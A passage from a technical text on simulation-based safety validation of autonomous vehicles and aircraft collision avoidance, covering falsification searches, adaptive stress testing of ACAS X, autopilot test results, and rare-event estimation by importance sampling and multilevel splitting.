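Engineers can also use simulation to get more information from a small number of real tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with $n$ real drives and simulate each of them. They then simulate $k$ further scenes for which they have no real result. If $F$ is a real measurement, $G$ is the simulated result for the same drive and $G'$ is the result for an additional scene, their estimate of the real average is

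$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary average of the real drives. The bracket corrects it for chance in the selection of those drives. If the real drives were in unusually light traffic, the simulated cars will keep a greater distance from other vehicles in those scenes than in the additional ones, and the formula will lower the estimate. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the correction according to how closely real and simulated results vary together. A constant simulator error doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels out inside the bracket.

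With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If $\rho$ is zero, the simulations contribute nothing. If it is close to 1 and there are many additional scenes, most of the variance disappears.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulations. They used it to estimate the test car's average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

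The result was much poorer for a walking robot. The researchers measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 real trials, and simulated the same trials along with 400 others. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by less than half a per cent. They used 50 of the real trials to train a small model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6 per cent, partly because those 50 trials could no longer count towards the estimate. A team therefore has to measure the correlation for its own system before it can say how much real testing the simulator will save.

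The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss safety problems that don't show up in an average. For the braking car, it could give a more precise average sighting distance, which the team already knows fairly well. It could not do the same for the collision rate. If none of the real drives ends in a crash, every real result is the same, and there is no correlation to measure.

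The method also assumes that the real and additional scenes are random samples of the same driving conditions. Developers often collect dangerous or unusual scenes on purpose, so they would have to correct for that selection before combining the results.

### Can a learned simulator qualify?

The simulator in the intersection test was partly learned. It uses neural networks to reconstruct recorded scenes and can generate new camera views if the car leaves its original path. Its high correlation shows that a learned simulator can pass a paired test for a particular measurement, at least in scenes close to the recordings. The comparison doesn't require understanding the networks' weights.

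The European guidance is less favourable, and one of its scales gives the lowest grade to models that fit experimental data without representing the underlying physics, because they cannot be relied on outside the range of those data. This is a reasonable concern about world models, because if they generate a scene that no fleet has recorded, there is no real drive to compare it with.

Other checks are possible but harder than usual. Engineers can make a generative model reproduce a scene by fixing the random numbers it uses, as the UNECE annex recommends for simulations that involve chance. They may have to withhold whole cities or seasons from training to keep the test data separate, because neighbouring frames from one drive are almost identical. They also have to repeat the comparison after retraining the simulator.

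Researchers and developers both consider this work unfinished. Peper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether neural reconstructions of scenes can support sound guarantees. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless-car developer that contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, hopes the standard will develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods", according to Highways News.

A sensible compromise is to limit the learned part of the simulator, using a network to generate the camera images and ordinary equations to move the car. Developers can then check each part separately, with a method that suits it. For the images, they can run the car's real detector on matched real and generated scenes and compare its outputs, which measures the differences that affect driving. If the system fails in a generated scene with no real counterpart, engineers can try to recreate part of the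 scene on a test track. A success in such a scene is much weaker evidence.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The part of a model that represents people is often the least tested. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly.

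Before certification, Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and adjust the trim to relieve the pressure. If necessary, they would follow an existing procedure to switch off the motor moving the tail. On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

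Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation with pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor fault that could cause it, according to a 2019 NTSB report. A false reading from that sensor also shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and can trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews faced several alarms at once, rather than the single problem given to the simulator pilots, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail, so a single assumed response could not represent both crews.

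A test that matched the real failure would have started with the faulty sensor and included all its effects in the cockpit. The NTSB recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for every alert and indication that pilots might face. It said Boeing should change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It wanted the same review for other airliners whose safety assessments relied on similar assumptions. It also asked the FAA to work with industry and human-factors experts on better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to make those methods part of certification.

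Developers of driverless cars make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to take over. If they allow a driver two seconds to respond in a safety calculation, they have to test that figure with drivers who have been idle for an hour and with all the alarms the fault would set off.

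## Searching the model for failures

Once engineers have checked a model well enough for its stated use, they can begin falsification, the search for disturbances that make the system violate its specification. A single such disturbance shows that something is wrong, and engineers can replay it as often as they need to find the cause.

### Using near misses as a guide

A falsification program repeatedly chooses disturbances, simulates a run, and scores how close the run came to a violation, using each score to choose the next disturbances. For a rule written in temporal logic, the usual score is *robustness*. As Corso and colleagues explain, a large positive value means the system stayed well clear of a violation, a small positive value means a near miss, and a negative value means the system broke the rule. Without a score, the program could not distinguish a near miss from an uneventful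 run, so it would have to guess at disturbances until a run failed.

In the braking example, only the sighting distance $D$ has varied from one approach to the next. For this search, suppose the braking $b$ varies too, following a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², independently of the sighting distance. The score is the distance left in front of the car when it stops:

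$$\rho = D - 10 - \frac{200}{b}$$

The car covers 10 metres during its half-second delay and needs another $200/b$ metres to brake from 20 m/s. A short search might go like this:

| Run | Sighting distance | Braking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 m | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| 2 | 50 m | 8 m/s² | 15 m |
| 3 | 50 m | 7 m/s² | 11.4 m |
| 4 | 40 m | 7 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| 5 | 36 m | 7 m/s² | −2.6 m (collision) |

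The program changes one value at a time and keeps each change that lowers the score. Random sampling from the same model would take about 760,000 runs, on average, to produce one collision.

Corso and colleagues warn that a score can also mislead the search if the variable with the largest values dominates it. For the aviation rule with limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the robustness at any moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, the margins are 4,500 and 200 feet, so the score is 4,500. Halving the vertical gap makes the encounter more dangerous but leaves the score unchanged. Some researchers rescale the variables to avoid this, while others score each variable separately and have the program select which one to reduce.

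### The likeliest failure

A search that only lowers the score soon produces implausible events, such as an approach where the detector reports the obstacle at 10 metres and the brakes hardly work. Traffic has many failures of this kind, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment.

Most-likely-failure search avoids such events by looking for the most probable violation. In the braking example, the probability density of an approach depends only on its distance $r$ from the average approach, measured in standard deviations:

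$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{D - 60}{5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b - 8}{0.5}\right)^2}$$

The density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so the likeliest collision is the one with the smallest $r$.

| Collision | Sighting distance | Braking | Standard deviations from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak braking alone | 60 m | 4 m/s² | 8.0 |
| Run 5 of the search | 36 m | 7 m/s² | 5.2 |
| Late sighting alone | 35 m | 8 m/s² | 5.0 |
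| Likeliest combination | 38 m | 7.1 m/s² | 4.7 |

The most likely crash combines a sighting distance of 38 metres with braking of 7.1 m/s², and its probability density is nearly four times that of a crash caused by late sighting alone. Neither value would cause a crash by itself. With average brakes, a car that sights the obstacle at 38 metres stops 3 metres short of it, and with an average sighting distance, a car braking at 7.1 m/s² stops more than 20 metres short. A team that tested the detector only with normal brakes, and the brakes only with a normal detector, could therefore miss the most likely crash.

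Rain that delays the detector and weakens the braking together would make the combination likelier still.

### Choosing a search method

Random search is a sensible first step because it needs no score and little tuning. If it finds failures in the first few thousand runs, a more elaborate method may not be worth the effort. Rarer failures call for a directed search. Corso and colleagues compare several kinds, and most of the table comes from their comparison. The row on generative models draws on more recent work.

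| Method | How it chooses disturbances | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws them from the model's probabilities | Failures are fairly common | Seldom finds rare failures |
| Optimisation | Adjusts a whole sequence to lower its score | Runs are short, or the simulator reveals only a score | Possible sequences multiply quickly as runs get longer |
| Tree search | Branches off from promising partial runs | The simulator can restart or replay a run exactly | Long runs need enormous trees |
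| Reinforcement learning | Trains a policy that picks each disturbance from the current state | Runs are long, or the simulator has randomness of its own | Needs many runs, and training can be unstable |
| Generative model | Trains a network to produce sequences that cause failures | Engineers want many different failures | Training is slow, and the network may still miss some kinds |

An optimiser can get stuck at a near miss that no small change makes worse. *Simulated annealing* reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a safer run to explore elsewhere. Evolutionary algorithms combine parts of two dangerous runs, which may produce a worse one.

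### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched for likely failures in prototypes of ACAS X while it was still in development. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, treats the search as a game against the system. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance $x$ in the current state $s$ and receives a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

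Here $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. If the reward $R_E$ is large enough, the program first searches for a failure and then for a more probable one, because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not access its internal state, so they could not save a simulation halfway and resume it. Their tree search therefore chose *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a simulator's random draws. It could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start, then branch off with a new one. The search needed no knowledge of how ACAS X made its decisions, so engineers could also apply it to a neural network.

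The encounter model supplied the starting positions for two aircraft and the probabilities of the pilots' actions. The search varied how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed. Once ACAS X issued an instruction to climb or descend, the simulated pilots always obeyed it, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. The simulation assumed perfect sensors.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random sampling found none in the same computing time. Several occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude after an instruction but before the pilots responded, so an aircraft told to climb started its climb from below the other one. Others involved fast turns, pilots who briefly flew against the instruction, or a sudden climb or dive towards the other aircraft.

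The search also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then gave all three the same vertical rate to follow, and they converged without gaining vertical separation.

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who already knew about the three-aircraft problem. The ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. Sudden manoeuvres were harder to deal with, because earlier instructions would prevent some collisions but cause more unnecessary alerts. The simulator left out the traffic warnings that pilots receive before an instruction, so sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than the model predicts.

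The 18 per cent comes from a search for pilot actions that would cause a near collision, in encounters that started from positions likely to lead to one, so it is not a failure rate. In almost 6 million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in every 5,700.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. The search started from 2,700 positions and found failures unique to ACAS X in 10 and failures unique to TCAS in 22. To avoid unnecessary alerts, ACAS X gives its instructions later, which sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. After a software update, the same kind of comparison can find situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

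### Generating many failures

A search for the most likely failure may keep returning variations of the same event. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce a wide range of failures instead. A *diffusion model*, the kind of network used in image generators, starts with random noise and changes it step by step into a realistic example of what it has learned to generate. This one produced sequences of sensor errors.

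In the simulation, a car enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second car enters from one of the four roads. The first car misjudges the other's position and speed at each of 23 time steps. In every training round, the diffusion model generates sequences of these errors, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on those that bring the cars closest together. The model therefore needs no recorded crashes.

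The researchers compared it with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the most dangerous runs. They also spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting over 1,000 random collisions for each direction. They used these to measure each method's *coverage*, which is how much of the collisions' variety it reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Other car comes from | Collisions, random sampling | Collisions, cross-entropy method | Collisions, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method | Coverage, diffusion model |
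|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | None | 1 in 5 | None | 0.80 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 106 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 63 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 77 | 1 in 208 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model was most useful when the second car came from the south, where collisions were rarest. When the car came from the north, the model produced collisions only about six times as often as random sampling, after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method produced more collisions in that case, but concentrated on fewer kinds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a method that tries unusual errors wastes more runs.

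The coverage of 0.43 from the west shows that a generative model can still miss much of the variety among collisions. The researchers knew this only because they had set the sensor noise high enough to produce a random sample of collisions for comparison. Nobody could collect such a sample with a much safer car.

### Tests of open autopilots

Engineers can sometimes calculate where failures are likely instead of searching for them. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They measured how quickly each autopilot could brake and accelerate, then calculated the smallest gap in traffic that it could use safely. They tested gaps around that size, where the car has to decide whether to go or wait. By their analysis, every test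 had a safe response.

| Manoeuvre | Tests | Tests with defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a main road | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lane | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

The defects include collisions, software crashes, blocked roads and broken traffic rules. All 781 merging defects were collisions. The tests used deliberately difficult situations, so the percentages do not show how often the autopilots would fail in ordinary traffic. A car that never moves would satisfy a specification that covers only safety. Similarly, Autoware had no lane-change defects only because it did not change lanes in any of its 381 tests.

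Some failures appeared only in a narrow range of conditions. In one merging test, Apollo started from rest while another car approached on the main road. It waited safely when that car began 85 metres from the merge and pulled out safely when it began 95 metres away. At 90 metres, with at least 90 metres of clear road beyond the merge, it pulled out just as the other car arrived and hit its side, a failure that tests at 80 and 100 metres would have missed.

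Li and colleagues tested no commercial autopilots. They answer the objection that companies build those with much more care by saying that their results agree with experience on real roads. The simulator also gave the autopilots they tested its own record of the surroundings, so the tests covered decisions and control but not the detection of other cars from camera images.

The same researchers later tested four learned systems, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, each of which uses a single trained model to drive from sensor data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports safety problems in all four, including collisions, traffic violations and cars that left the road or their planned route. Since the method gave each car a chance to respond safely, the failures suggest faults in the driving systems themselves.

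### Signs of a bad search

A long list of failures may contain only a few different problems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that generated 330 scenarios with 52 accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the tested car drove. Engineers should group failures by cause before counting them, then repair or exclude each known cause and search again.

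Some failures come from the simulator. An optimiser will exploit any modelling mistake that lowers the score, such as an obstacle that suddenly appears within the car's braking distance. Lee and colleagues found one near mid-air collision that began with the aircraft in positions they might never reach in real flight. Some of the random collisions Wang and colleagues found had odd trajectories because the simulated cars steered abnormally after impact. Someone therefore has to watch a sample of the failures and check whether each one depends on something that could happen outside the simulator.

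Other failures are impossible for any controller to prevent. Li and colleagues cite a manual review that attributed 151 of 192 accidents from the tool AV-Fuzzer to the other vehicles. In another method, the other cars kept to a constant speed whatever happened and were responsible for all 1,109 accidents. If a person steps out 20 metres in front of the braking car, the car will hit them, because it needs 30 metres to stop even when braking at 10 m/s². A late report of an obstacle that has been visible for 200 metres is different, because the detector is part of the car and engineers can improve it.

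Li and colleagues avoid unfair tests by assuming that other road users obey the traffic rules. This assumption would have excluded the Tempe crash, which Uber's car had time to avoid, so a team also needs tests in which people break the rules.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have missed them. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no near mid-air collision. A directed search also does not provide a failure rate, because it does not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur. By the failure-free formula, a thousand runs without a failure set an upper limit on the failure rate in the model only if they were sampled at random rather than chosen by an optimiser.

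A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence if the team can show that it covered the possibilities. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage based on the largest gap between tested points, or on how evenly the points fill the space. These work well for the two disturbances in the braking example, where a grid with 40 values of each takes 1,600 runs. Wang and colleagues' intersection example has four sensor errors at each of 23 steps, or 92 in all. Testing every combination of two values for each would take about $5 \times 10^{27}$ runs.

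The structure of the problem can reduce the number of runs needed. In the braking model, a later sighting or weaker braking always makes a collision more likely. If the car stops in time after seeing the obstacle at 38 metres and braking at 7.2 m/s², it will also stop in time whenever it sees the obstacle earlier and brakes harder, so that one run covers a whole region of the model.

Real autopilots often lack this regularity. Apollo collided at 90 metres even though it had behaved safely with less room. It also needed 31.7 metres to stop when it began braking at 15 m/s, but only 20.4 metres to stop from 15 m/s when it had begun braking at 20 m/s. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore did not guarantee one from the lower speed. Li and colleagues later tested eight autopilots and found that most lacked the consistency such arguments require, which they recommend designing autopilots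 to have.

Easy tests add little evidence, so a useful test puts the car in a situation where it will crash unless it reacts. Li and colleagues describe two cars approaching a merge at the same speed. They can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they will miss each other even if neither driver looks.

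A team can also test the search by adding a known fault to the controller, such as a detector that ignores grey vans at dusk, and recording how many runs the search needs to find it. Finding the fault is evidence that the search can find faults of that kind, though perhaps not others. If the search misses the fault, the team should improve it before drawing any conclusion from a search that finds no failures.

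## Estimating how often failures occur

A search can find a crash without showing whether it would happen once a week or once a century, which anyone deciding whether to release a car needs to know. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) also argues for estimating a rate because "correct" behaviour is hard to define. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck and harms nobody, it has broken a rule, but few people would call that a failure. The paper instead measures safety on a continuous scale, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often that measure falls below a limit in normal traffic.

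### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest method is *Monte Carlo* simulation. A program draws disturbances from the model's own probabilities, runs the simulator $n$ times and reports the share of runs that fail. If the true failure probability is $P$, the standard error of that share, as a fraction of $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}$$

Since $nP$ is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures occur in the runs. A relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. The braking car crashes once in 3.5 million approaches, so 100 crashes would take about 350 million runs. A computer can do these quickly when the model is two lines of algebra, but with a detailed driving simulator that takes ten seconds per run, one computer would need 110 years.

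### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws the disturbances from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the definition of the failure probability:

$$P = \int \mathbb{1}\{\text{fail}\}\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{\text{fail}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over draws from $q$. Each failing run counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure, and each safe run as zero. A failure that $q$ produces a thousand times more often than $p$ does therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method is valid as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$.

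For the braking car, let $q$ be a normal distribution with a mean of 35 metres and the original standard deviation of 5 metres. Half the simulated approaches now end in a crash. For a sighting distance $D$ in metres, the ratio of the two bell curves simplifies to

$$w(D) = e^{D - 47.5}$$

A crash after a sighting at 35 metres counts as about 4 millionths of a crash. One at 30 metres counts for 1/150 as much, because such a late sighting is much rarer on the road. The average over all runs is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, as it should be. The variance of a single weighted result is about $5.7P^2$, so the relative standard error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{5.7/n}$. It falls to 10 per cent after about 570 runs, roughly 1/600,000 of the number needed with plain simulation.

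The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal $P$, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this $q$ requires already knowing $P$, but engineers can approximate it. They can centre $q$ on the most likely failure found in an earlier search, or use the cross-entropy method to refit $q$ to the dangerous runs found so far. With a learned controller, they can also study versions saved earlier in training, which fail more often and sometimes in related ways.

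### Multilevel splitting for long runs

The weight is a product of one ratio for every disturbance at every time step, so it can vary enormously in a long run. Suppose several disturbances have no effect on whether the car crashes, but $q$ shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1.28, so ten multiply it by about 12 and fifty by about 270,000. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this growth as the reason most tests based on importance sampling cover only short scenes with few other road users.

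*Multilevel splitting* avoids weights by approaching failure in stages. The program first runs ordinary simulations and keeps the tenth that came closest to failing. The kept run that was farthest from failure sets the threshold. The program then copies the kept runs and slightly changes the disturbances in each copy, in line with the model's probabilities, rejecting any change that would move the run farther from failure than the threshold. It repeats this selection and copying until the threshold is failure. Multiplying the shares of runs kept at each stage gives an estimate of the failure probability.

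For the braking car, the score is again the distance left when it stops:

| Stage | Score threshold | Share of runs kept | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 13.4 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 9.5 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6.4 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 3.7 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 1.2 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 7 | 0 m (collision) | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

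Splitting takes at least 40,000 runs to reach a standard error of 10 per cent, compared with 570 for importance sampling. It takes more in practice because the altered copies resemble the runs they came from. Importance sampling is the better choice when there are few disturbances and a search has already found where the failures lie. Splitting suits long runs with many disturbances, but it needs a score that falls gradually as danger grows and a simulator that can repeat a run with small changes. A team with the resources to use both methods should compare the estimates, since the methods tend to go wrong for different reasons.

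### Failures the sampler misses

A sampler can miss an important failure and still give an estimate with a small standard error. Suppose the braking model also contains the leak described earlier, which halves the car's braking on one approach in a million and causes a crash on half of those approaches. The true crash probability in the model is now $7.9 \times 10^{-7}$. An engineer who still draws sighting distances around 35 metres, and samples the leak at its natural frequency, has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a leak in 570 runs. The estimate will be $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with a standard error of about 10 per cent, although the true probability is nearly three times as high.

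This estimate is still unbiased, because very occasionally a run will combine a leak with an ordinary sighting distance and receive a huge weight. A leaking car that crashes after a sighting at 55 metres counts as 1,800 crashes, which would push the estimated probability above 3. A single test can therefore give an estimate far from the correct long-run average.

Several checks can reveal the problem:

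- The weights of all runs, including the safe ones, should average about 1. In this test they would typically average a few hundredths, because the sampler rarely draws a sighting distance above 50 metres and 98 per cent of real approaches have one. The low average doesn't prove that a failure is missing, but it shows where the team has not looked.
- The *effective number of failures*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ over the failing runs, shows whether a few runs dominate. Here it is about 85, from some 285 crashes. A value of two or three would mean the estimate depends almost entirely on a couple of runs.
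- Every failure found by falsification should be a reasonably likely draw from $q$. A leak at an ordinary sighting distance would fail this check.
- A second sampler, centred somewhere else, should give a similar answer.

Once the team knows about the leak, it can correct the estimate by drawing half the runs as before and giving the other half a leak and an ordinary sighting distance. About 240 runs then give the full probability with a standard error of 10 per cent. Splitting can also miss the leak, because if none of the first runs has one, all the later copies may come from runs with late sightings.

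### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

A standard error is itself an estimate, and it can be badly wrong if the program has missed the runs with the largest weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for the number of runs a team has actually made. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary one. This *defensive mixture* prevents any weight from exceeding $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the failure probability is then no higher than

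$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average of the $N$ weighted results and $\hat{V}$ is their variance. If the aimed distribution fits the failures well, the variance is tiny and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With plain simulation it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Dietrich and colleagues first tested one car following another. They took starting positions that would be safe if the following car braked at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². The car crashed from 0.8 per cent of these positions, all near the edge of the set, and the new limit approached the true value much faster than the ordinary one. The gain was smaller for a simulated drone. After a million runs, the new limit was 1.38 per cent and the ordinary limit was 1.43 per cent, while the true failure rate was about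 1.37 per cent. The region the program had learned to target did not contain all the drone's failures, but the calculation could include the rest because 85 per cent of the runs came from the ordinary distribution.

These failures were fairly common, and the formula is much less useful for rare ones. For the braking car, with half the runs aimed at failures and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about $17/N$. Reducing that term to the size of the collision rate takes 60 million runs and gives a limit of about twice the true rate. Plain simulation would usually reach the same limit in about 20 million runs. The 570-run estimate needs so few runs because it relies on knowing where the failures are, and a guarantee that doesn't rely on that knowledge needs far more.

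### A failure mode the model omits

All these methods estimate the failure rate of the model, which can differ from that of the real system. Suppose the real detector never recognises one class of obstacle, which makes up one encounter in 100,000, and the model omits this failure. The estimated collision probability is still $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, with a standard error of 10 per cent, but the true probability is about $1.03 \times 10^{-5}$, or 36 times the estimate. A hundred times more runs would reduce the standard error to 1 per cent but would not correct the error caused by the omission.

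The omitted crashes would also be worse. In the modelled crashes, the car typically needs about another metre to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. A car that never detects the obstacle hits it at 20 m/s.

He and colleagues separate the total error into three parts: the sampling error, the difference between the simulated and real systems, and the difference between the simulated and real surroundings. A safety claim needs a limit on all three, but the standard error covers only the first. The missing obstacle class belongs to the second. He and colleagues suggest ways to measure the second and third parts, but describe both tasks as difficult.

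Real driving is better at revealing this kind of error. If the car made 300,000 real approaches to representative obstacles without a crash, the failure-free formula would show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes at most once in 100,000 approaches, whatever the cause. That limit is 35 times higher than the simulated rate. Any claim that the crash rate lies between the two figures depends on an argument that the model leaves out nothing important.

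### Training traffic to create danger

City traffic has no single sighting distance to shift, so a program has to choose which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to do this and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. They removed the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and trained the networks on the remaining dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light (University of Michigan, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, 2023). In the test, the surrounding vehicles usually behave normally, but at critical moments one may attempt a manoeuvre that endangers the tested car. The program weights the result by how likely that manoeuvre is in ordinary traffic.

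Removing the uneventful stretches matters because the rarity of dangerous situations makes training unreliable as well as slow. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) compares a network that learns from all the data with one that learns only from the dangerous part. If one situation in a million is dangerous, the training signal from all the data has at least a million times the variance of the signal from the dangerous part alone. The proof assumes that the network learns nothing on average from safe situations, and that the signal is about as strong in safe situations as in dangerous ones, which is most plausible early in training. Choosing the dangerous part is also difficult. Liu and Feng note in the 2022 version that it must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network must also learn from cases where the car avoided a crash.

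The researchers tested real automated cars on an urban track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti, both in Michigan. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, so collisions caused no damage. The *Nature* paper claims that the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and the university's account says it cuts the necessary miles by 99.99 per cent, or a factor of 10,000. These factors compare the method with ordinary driving in the same modelled traffic. They don't measure how closely the modelled drivers match real ones. The speed-up also depends on how rare crashes are, and there would be almost none for a car that crashed in every tenth run.

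The method also has to predict which manoeuvres will endanger the tested car. Since the car is a black box, the program predicts this using a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that if the real car is unsafe in situations that the surrogate handles well, the test will rarely create those situations and may underestimate the crash rate. The missed brake leak is a small example of this error. To address it, they combine several surrogates and adjust the share given to each as test results arrive. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic or using a single surrogate.

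### A crash rate for an open autopilot

Liu and colleagues used trained traffic to estimate a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the Autoware driving software. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town with intersections and roundabouts. At each moment, the program controlling the traffic scored every nearby vehicle by multiplying the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. It estimated that chance using a model of human driving as the surrogate for Autoware. It then made the vehicle with the highest score more likely to carry out its dangerous manoeuvres.

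The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. A difference this large would remain even if the model had considerable errors. Estimating this car's crash rate hardly required a rare-event method, because 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 100 crashes. Simulating that many crashes for a car as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million miles.

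The tests also exposed faults. In one roundabout, a vehicle that edged slightly into the car's path made the software plan a new route and then stop permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, and the developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real rate. But the researchers had adjusted how often these drivers overlook other vehicles and traffic lights to match the same Michigan crash records, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The researchers also gave the autopilot the true positions of all other road users, so the crash rate doesn't reflect perception errors. They also excluded laps in which the car got stuck, although a car that stops in a roundabout can endanger the traffic behind it.

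### From encounters to miles and hours

Simulations of a single situation give a failure probability per encounter, while regulators and the public usually want a rate per mile or per hour. If the car meets situation $i$ on average $r_i$ times per mile and fails with probability $P_i$ each time, the rate per mile is

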